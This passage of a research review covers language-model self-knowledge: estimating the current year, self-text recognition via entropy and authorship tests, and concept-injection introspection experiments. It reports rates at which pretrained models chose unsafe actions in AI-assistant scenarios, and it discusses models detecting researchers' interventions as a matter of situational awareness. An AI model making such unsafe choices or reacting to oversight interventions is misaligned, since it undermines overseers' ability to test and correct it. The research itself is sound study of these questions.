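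van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the assumed present in two ways. First they gave models the words "In [year] there" and found the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" was more probable than "was" or "were". Across 13 base models, this year was on average 0.85 years from the training cutoff. Size made little difference, since Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters all switched at 2022, against a cutoff of December 2023. Simply counting years and verb tenses in the last stage of OLMo 2's pretraining data gave 2023 or 2024, close to the models' own results. The verb tenses may therefore reflect word statistics without showing that a model can work out the date.

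The second method was to ask for the year directly. Base models received text to continue, and post-trained models received instructions. Over ten prompts, the base OLMo 2 1B model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the base 7B model's averaged 2016, with a standard deviation of 3.8 years. After instruction tuning, both models consistently gave 2023, the most common year in the tuning data, and later training stages changed their answers little.

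van Adrichem and colleagues then retrained the 1B model on altered instruction data. With every example containing a number of 1000 or more removed, the model consistently answered 2021. With all the years shifted by 200, it answered 2223. Instruction tuning thus made the answer consistent even without dates, and the dates in the data determined which year it was.

According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the OLMo 2 developers removed instruction prompts that mention a date cutoff from the 1B model's data but not from the 7B model's. Both models still gave 2023 as the current year, so the 1B model didn't need those prompts to give that answer.

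A model that always answers 2023 is three years behind in December 2026, and only the prompt can reliably correct it. When the system prompt gave a year, the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 1B repeated it correctly for 51 per cent of 351 target years. Including a year in the system prompt during instruction tuning raised this to 94 per cent, and the 7B model reached 100 per cent without that change. Here a larger model and a small change in post-training had nearly the same effect. Accuracy did not rise consistently with size in Gemma 3, where the 12-billion-parameter model scored 99 per cent and the 27-billion-parameter model only 30 per cent. In all of these models, the year implied by the verb tenses seldom shifted to the one in the system prompt.

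### Text about AI in the pretraining data

Larger models are often newer, and newer corpora contain more text about AI assistants. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of model size and training data by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on different corpora. They removed most discussion of AI from one corpus and left another unfiltered. They also added synthetic documents, at about 1 per cent of the tokens, to two more unfiltered copies. These documents showed AI systems behaving well in one copy and badly in the other. Each base model then chose between a safe and an unsafe action in scenarios that addressed it as an AI assistant.

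| Pretraining data | Unsafe choices, scenarios like those in the added documents | Unsafe choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The differences can't come from size, and the last row shows an effect on scenarios that the added documents didn't cover. Part of the effect remained after post-training. After the same instruction tuning and DPO, and with a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the unfiltered model made unsafe choices in 34 per cent of the first set of scenarios, compared with 9 per cent for the model with the well-behaved examples. The model with the badly behaved examples also did better than the unfiltered one, so pretraining effects don't always carry over in the same direction.

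These scenarios test what a model does in the role of an AI assistant, not whether it knows its name or maker. A corpus could change that behavior without teaching the model either fact. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could put identity questions to all four and measure how much the text about AI affects the answers.

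## Can models recognise text they wrote themselves?

Large post-trained models predict the next token with more certainty when reading their own text than when reading another model's, and base models show no such difference. Identifying the author when asked is harder. Even strong post-trained models do little better than guessing when the other possible authors are also chatbots.

### Llama 3 8B, base and chat

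Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) made an early comparison of a base model with its chat version in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. They had Llama 3 8B summarise articles or continue passages for which a human-written version also existed. They then showed the model one text at a time, with the original material and instructions, and asked whether it had written that text. The model scored a point when "yes" was more probable after its own text than after the human-written one. As with AUROC, a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't affect the score.

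| Dataset | Chat | Base | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN (news highlights) | 57.2% | 50.0% | +7.2 |
| XSUM (one-sentence news summaries) | 61.0% | 50.3% | +10.7 |
| DOLLY (summaries of Wikipedia articles) | 52.3% | 49.5% | +2.8 |
| SAD (continuations from the Situational Awareness Dataset) | 65.8% | 48.5% | +17.3 |

The paper's p-values imply a standard error of about 2.5 points for each score. The chat model therefore beat chance on three datasets but not on DOLLY, and the base model did not beat chance on any. Even on SAD, the chat model got about a third of the comparisons wrong.

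In a second test, the model saw two texts side by side and had to pick its own. The chat model did well at first, partly because it used length as a clue, and its texts were usually longer than the human ones. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own text from human text, but it lost most or all of its ability to tell its text from that of other chat models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Its remaining ability may have come from recognising assistant-style prose in general.

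Perplexity was another possible clue. It measures how unpredictable a model finds a text, and models usually find their own text predictable:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)), where T is the number of tokens

Always choosing the text with the lower perplexity would have picked the chat model's own text over the human one in 99 per cent of SAD pairs, 80 per cent of CNN pairs, 64 per cent of DOLLY pairs and 54 per cent of XSUM pairs. But the chat model's choices had little correlation with perplexity. The correlation did not exceed 0.16 in any comparison, and it was −0.04 for the SAD pairs with human text.

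Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model learned its own style during post-training. If it were only judging how human a text sounded, the base model should have done as well, since both were pretrained on the same human writing. The models' responses to text length support the conclusion more specifically. Both were sensitive to differences in length, but the base model wrongly treated shorter texts as more likely to be its own, while the chat model correctly favoured longer ones.

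Another explanation also fits these results. A model could learn how chatbots write from web text, and learn from post-training only that it is a chatbot. The chat model would then recognise assistant prose as its own without having learned anything about its particular style. The base model might know just as much about chatbots but have no reason to apply that knowledge to itself. Both explanations require post-training, but they differ on what the model learns from it.

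The activations of the two models suggest that the base model has some of the information. Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction in the chat model's activations that distinguished its own texts from human ones. Adding this direction at a middle layer made the chat model claim to have written nearly any text, and subtracting it made the model deny having done so. In the base model, the direction was also more active on the chat model's texts. Its activity correlated with the answer only in the chat model, and only weakly (about 0.11 for the model's own texts in SAD). Removing the direction cut the chat model's claims of authorship from about 50 per cent to under 30 per cent, but had no effect on the base model.

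### Output entropy

A model can also respond to its own text without anyone asking about authorship. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a response in output entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the probability of token v, and entropy is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. A model that gives two tokens a probability of one half each has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If it gives one of them 99 per cent, the entropy is 0.06 nats. The quantity exp(H) can serve as an effective number of options, which is 2 in the first case and about 1.06 in the second.

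Entropy measures how uncertain a model's prediction of the next token is, regardless of which token follows, whereas perplexity depends on that token. If a model's predictions are consistently more certain after text it wrote than after similar text from another model, then its computation distinguishes the two in some way. G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition. Low entropy alone doesn't establish it, because some text is easy for any model to predict. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages, but those texts differ in topic, format and quality as well as authorship.

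For a fairer comparison, G. and Lindsey had five post-trained models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B, DeepSeek 67B and Yi 1.5 34B) answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work and what causes earthquakes. Each model then read all five sets of answers, formatted as its own turns in a conversation. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers were simply the most predictable, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on Llama's. The observed result would happen about once in 3,000 times if each model's lowest entropy fell on one of the five sets at random.

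The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, had almost the same entropy when reading its own chat version's answers as when reading those from other companies' models. Putting the answers in the assistant's turn made only a modest difference. The base model had not written any of these answers, so this comparison doesn't test whether it recognises its own text. The Olmo 3 experiment below does, because each checkpoint read text it had written itself.

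### Both size and post-training

The difference also depends on model size, at least among post-trained models. G. and Lindsey repeated the comparison with 11 such models in four size classes. At around 2 billion parameters, a model's entropy was about the same on its own text as on other models' text, or slightly higher. Larger models had lower entropy on their own text, and the gap grew with each size class, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion parameters. A drop of 0.1 nats reduces the effective number of options by about a tenth, and a drop of 0.4 nats by a third.

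| | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 billion parameters | Not tested | About 0 |
| About 70 billion parameters | About 0 | 0.1 to 0.4 nats |

Recognising their own text is the clearest case in which models need both size and post-training. A base model with 70 billion parameters did not show this ability, and neither did a post-trained model with 2 billion. Assuming that small base models also lack it, the effect comes entirely from the interaction between size and post-training.

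The evidence for the size trend is weaker than the evidence for the difference between base and post-trained models. The four size classes contain different mixtures of model families, and only Qwen 2.5 appears in all of them. A 70-billion-parameter model has also often had more careful post-training than a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family, so some of the increase with size may come from better post-training.

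### When the effect appears in Olmo 3

G. and Lindsey also tested checkpoints from Olmo 3 32B's training. They gave each checkpoint its own answers and those of the five models above, presenting them as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn, and as plain text without a chat template.

| Checkpoint | As the assistant's turn | As the user's turn or plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Base | No difference | No difference |
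| After instruction tuning | Lower entropy on own text | Higher entropy on own text |
| After DPO | Lower on own text | Lower on own text |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the gap widening most here |

Instruction tuning thus produced an effect that depended on the assistant's markers, and DPO extended it to text without them. DPO did not similarly change how Olmo 3 internally separates tests from real use.

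Unlike the five-model comparison, this experiment has a weakness because Olmo's answers changed between checkpoints while the other models' answers stayed the same. If DPO made Olmo's prose more uniform, any reader would find it easier to predict, and the gap would widen without any improvement in recognition. Greater uniformity could explain part of the change at DPO, but it can't explain the result after instruction tuning, because the same answers had lower entropy than the other models' in one format and higher entropy in the other two.

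### Why recognition without practice is surprising

The effect appeared at instruction tuning and spread at DPO, before the stage with checkable rewards began. Both stages train on fixed answers, many of them written by other models (including DeepSeek-R1 for Olmo 3), so they might be expected to make a model most certain when reading those models' text. Reinforcement learning would be a more natural way for a model to learn to recognise its own text, because the model generates text and learns from the results.

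G. and Lindsey suggest an explanation based on input surprise, S = −log p(token), which is large when the model had given the latest token a low probability. They took a context with entropy H, appended one token and measured the entropy H′ of the next prediction. Across many contexts and tokens, the results roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a·(S − H)/H + β

The first term compares the token's surprise with the entropy, which is the average surprise when a model samples from its own unaltered probabilities. The term therefore averages zero on such text. Another writer's tokens will usually be more surprising, which raises the entropy because a is positive. For example, if a is 0.1, β is 0 and the entropy is 1 nat, a token with a surprise of 2 nats raises the entropy by 10 per cent, and one with a surprise of 1 nat leaves it unchanged.

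The sensitivity a was similar for the base and post-trained models reading web text and for the post-trained model about to answer in a chat. The intercept β was close to zero for both models on web text but strongly negative in the chat, so entropy fell there even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

This suggests a feedback loop. Instruction tuning makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn, so more of its own tokens there are unsurprising. These lower the entropy of the next prediction, which makes the following tokens less surprising still. The base Llama model shows a simpler version of this process. When G. and Lindsey made it sample mostly its more likely tokens, its entropy declined as the text went on, but when it sampled from its unaltered probabilities, the entropy stayed roughly flat. Post-training would only have to strengthen a response that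 pretraining had already produced, which would explain why the model needs no training on its own text.

An intervention supports part of this account. Adding the internal representation of high surprise to the post-trained model's activations raised its output entropy, and adding the representation of low surprise lowered it. But G. and Lindsey don't know how the model converts surprise into entropy or how much of the effect surprise explains. The account also doesn't explain why a 2-billion-parameter model would lack the effect.

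If the cascade fully explains the effect, "recognition" may be too strong a word, because a model could become more certain after predictable text without representing who wrote it. G. and Lindsey's experiments with roles show that the signal depends on more than the weights that produced the text. They told Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to write in one of eight roles and to read in another. Its entropy was lowest when the two roles matched, and lowest of all when both were the default assistant. The base model showed a much weaker version of this pattern. So the post-trained model responds to whether a text fits the character it is playing, and most strongly when that character is the one developers trained it to play.

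### Naming the author

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested explicit recognition in ten post-trained models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, on subjects such as remote work and renewable energy. All ten then read every text and chose its author from a list of the ten names. They were right 10.3 per cent of the time on one set and 10.9 per cent on the other, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

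GPT and Claude models had written 40 per cent of the texts but received 94.0 per cent of the models' guesses about authorship for short texts and 97.7 per cent for long ones. With that distribution of guesses, accuracy on the long texts could not have exceeded about 42 per cent. Five of the ten models never named themselves as the author of a short text, and six never did so for a long one. Telling the models beforehand that one of the ten had written the text made little difference.

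When Bai and colleagues asked "Who are you?", nine models always gave the right family, and GLM 4.5 did so half the time and otherwise called itself Claude. An inability to name themselves therefore doesn't explain why the models did poorly at recognising their own text. The written reasoning of four of the models suggests that they relied on reputation, often attributing good writing to the companies they described as the best. GPT-5 sometimes rejected its own name on the grounds that no such model existed yet.

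A separate yes-or-no question, "Did you generate this text?", gives weaker evidence of failure than Bai and colleagues suggest. Average accuracy was 82.1 per cent for short texts and 72.3 per cent for long ones, below the 90 per cent that a model would score by always answering "no". But a model with a real ability to recognise its own texts can also score below 90 per cent. Suppose one text in ten is its own, and it answers "yes" to 50 per cent of its own texts and 25 per cent of the others. Its accuracy is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 75 = 72.5 per cent, even though its "yes" rate is 25 percentage points higher for its own texts. The low averages therefore show that models answered "yes" to too many texts they had not written, but not whether they answered "yes" more often to their own.

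Later work found that results depend heavily on the form of the test. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested up to 21 post-trained models on summaries, conversations, code and answers to safety questions. Accuracy was typically higher when models compared two texts than when they judged one. Models also tended to claim the text they thought better as their own, so they did well against weaker writers and could fall below chance against stronger ones. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how each model would do against a writer with an equal rating on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. The estimates were above chance for 21 of 23 model configurations when the texts appeared in pairs in the user's turn, but for only 8 of 12 when single texts appeared in the assistant's turn. All 12 of those single-text estimates were within 5 points of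 chance.

### How implicit recognition and explicit failure can both hold

The findings are compatible partly because they concern different quantities. G. and Lindsey report average entropy over all the tokens in 20 answers. A gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats between averages could be quite reliable even if individual texts overlap considerably. To name an author, a model must judge a single text, and the average gap doesn't show how often a judgement based on entropy would be right.

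The model would also have to treat its own certainty as evidence of authorship, which is unreliable because it can be just as certain about text that someone else wrote. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), Llama 3.1 70B Instruct judged whether "Me" or "Someone else" had written a text. It correctly attributed famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence to someone else, although it could predict them almost word for word. A model that attributed every predictable text to itself would have got these passages wrong.

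A further experiment by G. and Lindsey indicates that explicit answers depend on a separate mechanism. They asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct an open question, such as to think of a food, and wrote the first few words of its answer, such as "Haggis is". When they then asked the model about the opening, its probability of answering that someone had supplied it ranged from 0.56 to 0.99 across five subjects. Next, they replaced what the model had stored while reading the question with what it would have stored for a question about haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for four subjects and to 0.16 for the fifth. The model had apparently compared the answer with a topic it had already selected. Replacing only the part that lay along the directions for surprise and entropy didn't change the model's answer, and the remaining part produced the whole effect.

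This mechanism would help little with the texts Bai and colleagues used. Those came from earlier conversations, so the model reading them had no stored plan to compare them with. It would have to recognise a style, which is harder when every candidate is a chatbot. The text's format also had opposite effects on the two kinds of recognition. The entropy difference was strongest when answers appeared as the assistant's own turns, while St. Amand and colleagues found that explicit recognition was typically less accurate in that position.

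Much of the apparent success at explicit recognition comes from comparisons with human writers, where a model can do well by spotting machine prose without knowing which prose is its own. In G.'s study, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct gave "Me" a probability of about 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for human ones, but it was about as confident that it had written summaries by its base version. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models judge whether people or machines had written 16,000 texts. The best detector, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was right 99.2 per cent of the time on average, but the 15 models had no consistent advantage on their own texts.

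Even for that easier distinction, a model may have more information than it uses. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, trained a linear classifier on the activations of four post-trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It separated each model's summaries of BBC articles from human ones with an AUROC of at least 0.985, even without the article. In Ackerman and Panickssery's test, Llama 3 8B answered questions about BBC summaries correctly only 61 per cent of the time. However, the classifier had an advantage over Llama because it was trained on thousands of labelled examples.

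Post-training can give a model labelled examples of its own writing. St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three models, of 8 to 30 billion parameters, on small balanced sets of texts labelled as the model's own or another's. The models generally became better at recognising their own writing in formats and subjects that the training had not covered. The same method also taught GPT-OSS 20B to identify Qwen 3 30B's writing as its own, and it afterwards ranked Qwen's answers higher when acting as a judge. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model to claim whatever style the labels mark as its own, whether or not it wrote the text.

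## Can models detect changes to their own internal states?

Some post-trained models can sometimes tell that a researcher has altered their activations. Base models fail when asked whether this has happened, because they answer "yes" about as often when nothing has changed. However, at least one base model can often say which sentence a change affected. Part of the ability therefore seems to come from pretraining, while post-training strongly affects whether a model reports a change.

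### The concept-injection test

The usual test is concept injection, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* introduced with Anthropic's Claude models. Because the researchers make the change themselves, they know what a correct report would be. For the concept "bread", the test works as follows:

1. The researchers give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, just before it answers. They subtract the average activation for many other words, which leaves a vector v for bread.
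2. In a new conversation, they tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials.
3. They ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. In injected trials they add the vector to the activations h while the model reads the question and answers it: h′ = h + α·v, where α is the strength. In control trials they add nothing.
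4. Another model grades the answer for detection (whether it claims to notice an injected thought) and for naming the concept. Incoherent answers count as failures.

Detection is more interesting than naming the concept. Adding a bread vector makes a model more likely to write about bread, so it could name the concept without detecting anything, whereas the word "yes" has no such connection to bread. An answer that mentions bread before claiming to detect a thought doesn't count as a success, because the model could have inferred the thought from its own words.

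Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best strength and at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The production Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. None of the base models in the study scored above zero once false alarms were subtracted.

### Gemma 3 27B before and after post-training

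*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* ran the test on both versions of Gemma 3 27B.

| Version | Strength α | "Yes" when injected | "Yes" in controls | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 to 4 | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% | −2.8 to −0.6 |
| Post-trained | 2 | 10.8% | 0% | +10.8 |
| Post-trained | 4 | 38.2% | 0% | +38.2 |

Only discrimination (hits minus false alarms) ranks the two models properly, because the base model's "yes" answers don't indicate whether an injection took place. Hit rate alone would make the base model look almost four times as good as the post-trained one at strength 2, and about equally good at strength 4.

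The prompt format doesn't explain the difference. The base model received the conversation as plain text with speaker labels. In that format, the post-trained model detected fewer injections but still gave no false alarms. It did make false claims when the experimenters turned the conversation into a story or named the speakers Alice and Bob. The base model's false alarms may have a similar cause, since nothing leads a base model to treat the scene as anything but fiction.

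The post-trained model's perfect record in control trials also has limits. The experimenters numbered the trials from 1 to 10 and found that some higher numbers led the model to report false detections. For example, "Trial 30" reliably produced a report about apples.

Results also varied widely between concepts. At strength 4, the post-trained model detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90 per cent of the time and never detected 63. For example, it always detected "garlic" but never "silk". Gemma tended to detect concrete, sensory concepts best, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". The result of comparing two models on a short list of concepts could therefore depend on which concepts the researchers chose.

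### The effect of preference training

To find the stage responsible, the same experimenters tested the public checkpoints of Olmo 3.1 32B, a later version of Olmo 3 32B. The base and instruction-tuned checkpoints both had many false alarms. False alarms fell to about zero at DPO, which was also the first stage with positive discrimination. The experimenters then trained their own variants on 5,000 preference pairs from Olmo's public data.

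| Checkpoint or training | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|
| Official instruction-tuned checkpoint | −11.5 |
| Official DPO checkpoint | +9.8 |
| DPO on 5,000 pairs, starting from the instruction-tuned checkpoint | +14.4 |
| DPO on 5,000 pairs, starting from the base checkpoint | +8.4 |
| Another contrastive method on the same pairs | +14.3 |
| Instruction tuning on the preferred answers alone | −13.5 |
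| DPO with the preferences shuffled at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with every preference reversed | −21.8 |

The experimenters credit the contrastive objective, meaning one that compares two answers to the same request. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, DPO minimises:

loss = −log σ(β·[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))])

Here π(y) is the probability the model now gives an answer y, π₀(y) is the probability it gave before this training, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. If training doubles the probability of both answers, the two terms cancel and the loss stays at 0.693. If training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, the loss falls to 0.626 with β = 0.1. Instruction tuning on the preferred answer would lower its own loss equally in both cases, because it ignores the rejected answer.

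The variants support this explanation well. Training on the preferred answers alone left discrimination negative, so good examples were not enough. The other contrastive method worked about as well as DPO, so the effect doesn't depend on DPO's formula. Shuffling removed the information about which answer was better but kept the formula and the texts, and the gain disappeared. DPO also worked on the base checkpoint, which means instruction tuning isn't a necessary first step.

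The subject of the preference pairs mattered less. Leaving out any one domain, such as mathematics, code or safety, still gave +8.3 to +14.2 points. Training on a single domain gave from +3.8 points with safety data to +14.9 with multilingual data. Safety data would probably have done better if models learned to avoid false alarms mainly from examples about their own nature. The experimenters could not explain how general preference pairs produce this ability.

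Their explanation fits Gemma less well. The base model scored −2.7 points and Google's post-trained version scored +38.2. Applying DPO to the base model raised its score to +4.6 at best, reproducing only about 18 per cent of the gain from Google's post-training. With β = 0.1, the best of the three values they tried for Olmo, Gemma scored −4.9. Google's recipe probably includes other data or stages that matter, which a short run of DPO on another developer's preference data can't reveal.

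Counting only the trials in which the model also names the concept could have been misleading. The Olmo variant trained on preferred answers alone detected and named the concept in 4.6 per cent of injected trials, compared with 3.5 per cent for the official DPO checkpoint. A model that answers "yes" very often will get some names right because the injected vector makes it more likely to produce them.

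### Base models can say where a change happened

A model's answer to a yes-or-no question depends both on whether it detects a change and on how readily it says "yes". Researchers can avoid this bias towards "yes" or "no" by making a change in every trial and asking where it is. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed models two sentences and disturbed the activations of one, either by adding random noise or by setting random entries to zero. These disturbances have no meaning that could influence the answer. The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B identified the disturbed sentence more often than chance, and every later checkpoint was right more than 95 per cent of the time.

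Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, made the choice harder by using nine sentences, which puts chance at 11.1 per cent. They added either a concept vector or a random vector to one sentence. The base version of Olmo 3 32B identified the right sentence in 89.6 per cent of trials when they added the vector at the first layer, and in 37.7 per cent when they added it six layers later. They had picked the first-layer setting because it gave the best results, so 89.6 per cent is close to a ceiling. Both figures are far above chance, with no post-training and no chat format, though Olmo 3's base training includes some instruction data.

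Rubin and colleagues also tracked the ability through pretraining. Before training, a probe could locate the change 37.2 per cent of the time, because attention carries traces of any disturbance to later tokens. After 8.4 billion training tokens, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, but the model's own answers were still at chance. The architecture therefore supplies a trace of the change, and the model learns to use it in its answers later in pretraining.

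This seems to conflict with the finding that detection requires preference training. Fornasiere and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They also asked a yes-or-no question about a single disturbed sentence, and found that DPO made Olmo 3.1 32B less likely to say "yes" when uncertain without lowering its sensitivity. DPO could therefore have improved discrimination simply by raising the threshold for "yes".

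But a change of threshold can't be the whole explanation. If an injection makes a model more inclined to say "yes", discrimination can't fall below zero at any threshold, yet the instruction-tuned checkpoint scored −11.5. The grading may partly explain the negative score, because strong injections make answers incoherent and the grader counts incoherent answers as failures to detect. A model that says "yes" in most control trials would lose hits this way and could score below zero. Checking this would require regrading the raw answers.

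Evidence from inside the models also suggests that noticing a change and locating it are separate steps. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) marked ten tokens in a prompt, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and had the model choose a position or "none". In three post-trained models, one small group of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) influenced whether the model reported any position, and another influenced which position it reported. Restoring the first group to its normal state suppressed reports even when the second group still carried information about the location.

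*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a similar gate in Gemma 3 27B. Certain features of the network push the model towards answering "no" by default, and the model reports an injection only if the injection suppresses them. When the experimenters reset these features to their normal level during injected trials, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. In the base model, the most important of these features responded much more weakly to injections, so post-training may have built much of the gate on top of a signal that pretraining had already produced.

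### Training that hides detections

Post-training also suppresses correct reports, as the earlier experiment on trained denials showed. Removing learned refusal from the post-trained Gemma 3 27B raised its discrimination at strength 2 from 10.8 to 56.5 points. The share of trials in which it both detected and named the concept rose from 4.6 to 24.1 per cent. At this strength, the post-trained model's discrimination is about 12 points higher than the base model's with refusal intact and about 58 points higher with refusal removed. Two parts of post-training evidently have opposite effects on discrimination, and the official model's score reflects only the net result.

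The size of this effect varies, and for Olmo 3.1 32B the average gain at strength 2 was negligible. A second experiment suggests that trained denial is the cause. Five post-trained models received further preference training that favored answers affirming that they have internal states over answers denying it. Detection generally rose while false alarms stayed near zero. When the models were instead trained to sound more emotional, they produced many false alarms, so the improvement didn't come from a more expressive style.

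*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested Anthropic's production Claude models and "helpful-only" variants post-trained to avoid refusals. Some older production models tended not to cooperate with these tests, and their helpful-only variants did better. The variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 reported significantly more real injections than imaginary ones, although some other variants had many false alarms. Each variant shares its pretraining with the production model, so the differences between them must come from post-training.

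A model may also carry a signal that never reaches its answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues traced one in a Qwen model with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into token probabilities as if the network ended there. They injected concept vectors at layers 21 to 42 of 64 and removed them before questioning the model. The "yes" signal emerged only at about layer 48, peaked around layers 58 to 62, and then faded near the end of the network.

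The wording of the question made a large difference. When the prompt correctly described the injection but gave no further information, the model scored 50.1 per cent, where chance was 50. When the prompt vaguely asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the score was 68 per cent. The vague question may avoid triggering a trained denial. It is also easier, because a model in which the concept of cats was salient could answer "yes" without detecting that anyone had injected it.

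In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found the same fading in two much larger models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Even in trials where these models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times its level in control trials. On ordinary questions with the answer "no", injections lowered the ratio, so a general push towards "yes" can't explain the signal.

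Refusal training is one possible cause of the fading. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues list two others that they did not test. Pretraining text rarely shows a machine correctly reporting its internal states, so "no" may be the more likely continuation. The question may also be so unfamiliar that the model falls back on a cautious answer.

### What do the models notice?

Injections can also make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question, as *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports for Llama 3.1 8B. Across a range of layers and strengths, an injection shifted the model towards "yes" on the detection question by the same amount as on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, with a correlation of 0.999 between the two shifts. Claude Opus 4.1 showed no such effect in a similar control, so a bias towards "yes" can explain some results but not all.

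Lederman and Mahowald used stricter controls that resembled the detection question. They asked Qwen3 235B whether another model had received an injection, and at many layers it said "yes" as often as it did about itself. Even at a layer where the two rates clearly differed, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials. It still said "yes" more often about injections into itself, which suggests a real effect mixed with a good deal of suggestibility.

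Their main finding is that models can notice an injection without knowing its content. Qwen detected up to 53.9 per cent of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent of trials. When it named a wrong one, it fell back on common, concrete and pleasant words, and 74.8 per cent of the time the answer was "apple". If the model had partial access to the content, one would expect its mistakes to resemble the injected concept, such as "cake" for "bread".

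Three further experiments separate detection from naming:

- Putting the concept word into the model's earlier reply raised correct naming by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4.
- Ending the injection before the model began to answer hardly changed detection, but correct mentions of the concept fell sharply at later layers.
- Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, whereas correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

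The last two results suggest that the continuing injection gradually steers the answer toward the right word after the model has detected something unusual.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have contrary evidence. They gave their Qwen model a numbered list of nine concepts and read its choice from a late layer. The model picked "programming" almost every time that was the injected concept, and "death" in 89 per cent of cases, but it never picked "cats" or "bread". Information about the content clearly survived the removal of the vector. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a concept can keep influencing a model that doesn't recognise it as injected, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

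Even when a model judges that something is unusual, it may not be detecting a change to its activations specifically. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected into its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed the ordinary test, often reported these prompts as injections. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injections.

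Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting anomalies, which does not require monitoring their own states. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal anomaly is a form of introspection, provided that the model's report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of it. The difference matters a lot in practice for situational awareness. A model that only detects that something is odd could react to a researcher's intervention, but it would react the same way to a strange prompt and couldn't work out what the researcher had done.

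### Does size matter?

There is much less evidence on the effect of model size than on that of post-training. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the original study, performed best, but performance among the other Claude models was not strongly related to capability. The models also differed in many ways besides size, a limitation noted in the study.

Open models show no consistent trend with size either. Qwen3 235B detected more injections than the smaller Gemma 3 27B, but also more than the larger Llama 3.1 405B. On the ten-position task of Zou and colleagues, where chance is 10 per cent, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model located 54.5 per cent of injections, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 44.3 per cent and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model 66.0 per cent. Zou and colleagues had selected the 300 concepts that worked best for each model, which raises all three scores, but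 even a 4-billion-parameter model can evidently do the task.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues provide the closest comparison of model sizes within one family. When the prompt included their document about introspection, accuracy was 69.6 per cent for their 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and 88.6 per cent for the 72-billion-parameter one. The smaller model was a version specialised for programming, so the two differed in training as well as size. Estimating how much the benefit of preference training depends on model size would require testing base and post-trained versions at several sizes, which none of these experiments did.

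## Can models predict their own behaviour?

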